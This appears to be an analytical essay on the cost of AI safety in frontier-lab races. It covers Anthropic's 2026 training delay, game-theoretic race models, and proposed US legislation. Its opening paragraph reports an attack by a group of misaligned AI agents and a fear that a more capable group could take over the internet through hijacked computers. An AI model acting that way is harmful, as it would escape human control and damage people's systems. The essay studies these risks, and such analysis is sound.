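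In September Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

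Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can, so a month of delay now improves safety more than it would have then. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reason to accept an alignment tax even if nobody has reduced it.

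The only part of the September plan that Anthropic committed to without waiting for other labs was giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Amodei wanted the slowdown itself to be coordinated, so that labs would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage. Anthropic had already argued that one lab pausing alone would merely "change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

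### The size of the November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it from theft. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted the decision and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment.

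Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay is nearly half of it. That is a large share, but under the 2013 model a leader could still accept it, even at full enmity.

The six-week delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so most of the progress toward those capabilities continues too.

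The six-week and three-day figures can both be right. The alignment team gets six more weeks before a particular training run begins, but Anthropic's research falls behind by only three days. Customers may wait longer for the product, and Anthropic may lose sales. If that is how it works, delaying a training run gives more time for alignment work on that model and sets Anthropic back fairly little. It does much less to give governments or other labs time to prepare.

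Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effects add up because the wait applies to each new model, while the training delay happens once. For now, Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

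It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be a deception serious enough for an employee to expose. A third pointed to the pause's other burdens, including the transfer of researchers. Outsiders would need Anthropic's earlier training schedule to settle the question.

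Investors did not appear to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading can't isolate the effect of the delay, especially less than two weeks after the company went public.

Anthropic's written policy did not clearly require it either. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. That may satisfy the first condition of Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead. The second condition is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which is hard to show when rivals are only a few months behind. Anthropic therefore probably gave up more than it had promised to.

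### What the labs did not give up

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, judges Anthropic by the sacrifices it declined to make. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. For example, outside evaluators have little power if the company can dismiss them, whereas bank supervisors are backed by the government and the threat of fines.

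Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety rules, made a similar case with a list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the withdrawal of the promise to pause. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices from the past year. Anthropic had supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, built unusually strict biological safeguards, delayed the release of its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. Amodei argued that these sacrifices far outweighed Calvin's examples and that some of the examples were ordinary business. He admitted that others were mistakes.

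Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's sacrifices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. The two lists are also hard to compare, because most items have no published price and few are alignment taxes. Lost sales in China, for instance, do not make a model better aligned, though they do show that Anthropic will give up revenue for reasons other than profit, which would be unexpected if the simplest argument from competition were right.

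Karpf's objection is strongest when applied to longer delays. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Six weeks is about a ninth of one year, the shortest of these delays. A lab with a lead of a few months could not delay for even a year without falling behind, unless its rivals slowed down too.

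## Rules that would make every lab pay, 2023 to 2026

A rule that binds every competing lab equally would spare labs from having to slow down alone, and in the 2013 race model it would not change who wins. Labs that don't yet know their ranking should welcome such a rule. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for each lab's expected payoff before anybody knows who is ahead. The payoff is proportional to the chance of avoiding disaster. For two labs with enmity of 0.5, it is 0.75 times that chance, so a rule that raises the chance from 70% to 100% raises each lab's expected payoff from about 0.53 to 0.75, whatever the size of the tax.

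But the rule works only if labs obey it, and a larger tax makes cheating more tempting. Suppose the leader is two months ahead, enmity is 0.5 and full safety takes six months. If the leader complies, the runner-up can win by skipping just over two months of safety work and doing the other four. Its AI then works as intended with a probability of about 0.67, so cheating is worth 0.67 to the runner-up, while complying is worth only 0.5, the value it places on a rival succeeding safely. The runner-up therefore cheats, which creates a one-in-three chance of disaster.

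If full safety takes three months, the runner-up still has to skip two of them, which leaves time for only a third of the work. Cheating is then worth 0.33 and complying is still worth 0.5, so the runner-up complies. In general, cheating is worth 1 − lead/τ and complying 1 − *e*, so cheating is worth more only when the lead is below *e*τ.

An unenforced rule therefore achieves nothing in this model, because a leader whose lead is large enough to deter cheating would have chosen full safety anyway. When the lead is smaller, deterring cheating takes an expected penalty of *e* − lead/τ, on a scale where winning is worth 1. In the example, that is 0.17 for a six-month tax and 0.33 for a twelve-month one. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the actual penalty has to be twice the expected one. In a dead heat, the expected penalty has to equal *e*, however small the tax is.

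The same rule may also delay some labs more than others. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and needs six months to comply, while the runner-up is better at alignment and needs only three. The runner-up gains three months and takes the lead. If researchers halve both delays, it gains only a month and a half and stays behind. A smaller alignment tax therefore makes a common rule less likely to change who wins, which gives the leader less reason to oppose it.

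### Changing the price of computing power

Governments could also influence safety by changing what labs pay for computing power, or compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a lab's chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe. The paper calls this trade-off the "safety tax" and measures it with θ. If performance doubles while safety spending stays the same, the odds of a safe outcome fall by a factor of 2<sup>θ</sup>.

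Making compute more expensive for every lab increases safety only if θ, the size of the alignment tax, is greater than α/β, where α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. If both grow with the square root of compute, the threshold is 1. For example, if a price rise made every lab halve its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of a safe outcome would rise by 41% at θ = 2, because the less capable systems would be much easier to make safe. At θ = 0.5 the odds would fall by 16%, because the loss of safety research would matter more.

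A government could instead subsidise one lab. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, since rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy, however, can make a safe outcome less likely. When the tax is fairly large, helping the stronger lab is better than helping the weaker one, because closing the gap between them intensifies the race. When the tax is very large, giving no subsidy is safest.

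These results come from solving the model for many sets of parameter values, not from general proofs. The large-subsidy result also assumes that labs want powerful AI only to beat their rivals. A lab that wanted it sooner for its own sake might spend the subsidy on speed.

### A model with three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) compared three labs racing with the same labs under a common rule on speed. The model covers the "takeoff period", from AI that automates the engineering side of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

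In the model's race scenario, labs put 50% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. These figures are inputs that Gan took largely from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also set the commercial value of arriving early so that labs would choose the 50% share. The model's contribution is therefore its comparison of the race with other arrangements.

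Under the common rule, every lab uses the research share that is best for the three together, which is 0.06%. This stretches the takeoff period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%. The labs would jointly accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.25%, but a racing lab would accept it only if the reduction were at least 8.3%. About 7.5 percentage points of that 8.3% come from the lab's fear of losing the commercial prize, and another 0.5 come from its counting only a third of the danger it adds.

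| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 50% | 75% |
| Race, with safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| One restrained lab and two racing | 0.06% and 35% | 57% |
| Race, with 25% of compute on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

When only one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% share, the other two slow down part of the way. Risk then falls 27% as much as it would if the rule bound all three.

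Requiring every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% helps more, but the risk is still 54%, partly because labs respond by speeding up. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which is the closest thing in the model to a smaller alignment tax. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their original speed, but because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. Over the range of improvements Gan tested, the faster race cancels 26 to 34% of the benefit.

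So most of the benefit of a smaller tax remains when labs race. Doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the risk under racing to 44%, still far above the 6% under a common rule. The 25% improvement lowers risk by about nine percentage points in the race but only one in the coordinated slowdown, where there is less risk to remove, though the proportional reductions are similar.

Safety spending costs labs nothing in the model, because the extra compute comes out of customer service and Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. That is a serious limitation for a question about cost. When labs spend 25% of their compute on safety, they put the other 75% into research and serve no customers. Real labs need the income, so they would probably speed up less than labs in the model, and they would also resist the safety requirement more. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and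 fixes each lab's research share for the whole period.

The case for a common rule is weaker if the danger is lower. When Gan reran the model with a 25% risk at full speed, the rule cut the risk to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below a risk of about 12%, no value of the commercial prize makes labs choose the assumed racing speed, so the model is of little use to people who think the danger is that small. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, although those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

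Gan found that even without a rule, all labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they published their capability research immediately, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish after a delay, and foreign labs can also read what they publish.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

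The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and places no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. Turning the same four commitments into law would not change that incentive. The audits could still reduce risk by catching a dangerous AI system, an effect Gan's model doesn't measure.

Amodei's outline for legislation, published two months later, goes further. It has five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a lab wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that, on generous assumptions, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research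 by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

To control the pace of frontier AI development more generally, Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a rule, the easier it is to align a model, the shorter the delay, so labs have a reason to reduce the tax. A fixed waiting period doesn't give them that reason, because it lasts just as long for a lab that has solved its alignment problems. Lifland's group would rather cap the compute that labs use for AI research, a policy closer to the common rule in Gan's model.

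Members of Congress have proposed three major bills, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What labs would have to do | Who would pay | Limit on speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Labs, which hire their own auditors | None |
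| Amodei's principles (outline) | Assess risks, pass tests and admit evaluators | Labs, apart from any testing by government agencies | A 60 to 90 day wait, and blocks at capability thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act | Undergo independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Labs | None, except by blocking a model |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Labs, including the cost of waiting for approval | None on research, but approval can delay release |
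| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators | Labs, with the government supplying evaluators | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The entries on who pays are partly inferences from who does the work. Under all five proposals, the labs pay for compliance and bear any delay. Public money would presumably cover the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act, unless the final law charges labs a fee.

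Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with speed. It would let CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, limit either the growth of capabilities or the inputs to frontier development, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also lists civil penalties for violations. These penalties matter because a burdensome rule needs strong enforcement, as the cheating example shows.

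The act's main weakness is delay. The government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to stop a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the entire takeoff in Gan's racing scenario.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes existing laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These requirements are among the less burdensome parts of the alignment tax, so the state laws are a poor guide to whether labs would obey a rule that delayed them by months.

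### Capture, China and secrecy

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping rules for its own benefit, Axios reported in December. Established labs might support requirements that newcomers cannot afford. A compliance bill of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of spending for a lab that spends $50 billion, but half of spending for one that spends $100 million. Low compliance costs would weaken this objection.

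Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, scaled its duties to the size of the developer. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it targeted only a handful of companies. Scaling the duties protects start-ups well below the frontier, but a start-up that caught up would still face the full cost.

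Capture can also make rules too weak. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were.

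Supporters of regulation answer that the government should write the standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for this and for mandatory independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that the law should require every company to have monitors inside its labs. Amodei's November outline seems stricter than the leaked draft, since it would let the government block any model that poses an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as adding that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield labs from lawsuits. The history of the leaked draft is a good reason to judge any bill by its final text rather than its sponsors' intentions.

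Rivals in China are a harder problem, because an American law that binds every American lab is still unilateral restraint by the United States. The race model's lead condition gives a rough idea of how much delay the United States could accept from such a law. If American labs are eight months ahead and enmity is 1, the limit is eight months. Amodei's waiting period would fit within that limit on Lifland's estimates, but the 51 extra months in Gan's coordinated takeoff would not.

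A domestic slowdown may shrink the US lead over China less than it appears to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that it would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have weaker American models whose outputs they could train on and less advanced algorithms to steal. Amodei adds that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can protect its lead by tightening chip controls.

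Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time alignment needs. Amodei seems to think that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks alignment needs many years, which would far exceed the American lead, and therefore wants an immediate pause followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. The United States can accept an alignment tax of a few months on its own, but if the tax is many years, American labs could accept it without losing the race only under a rule that also binds China.

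Secrecy makes any of these rules harder to sustain. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. If the danger is low, firms won't hold back however short the lag is, and if it is high, they can keep holding back however long the lag is. At intermediate levels of danger, they can keep holding back only if the lag is short enough.

Faster safety research, which acts like a smaller time tax, lets firms sustain restraint despite a longer lag. Fudenberg and Koh don't give figures for this, but some can be calculated from their formula. The figures here assume a constant risk of disaster whenever capabilities are ahead of safety (λ = 0.75, with α = 2, β = 1 and *r* = 3). If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, they can sustain restraint with a lag of up to 0.27 units of time. At 60% of top speed, the limit rises to 0.83,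 and at 62.5% or more, they can sustain restraint with any lag.

Governments can also shorten the lag. Evaluators inside a lab would see a new model before its release, and under the SAFE AI Act they would test it before the lab could use it internally. That would deter cheating only if the evaluators could quickly report their findings to an agency with the power to act.
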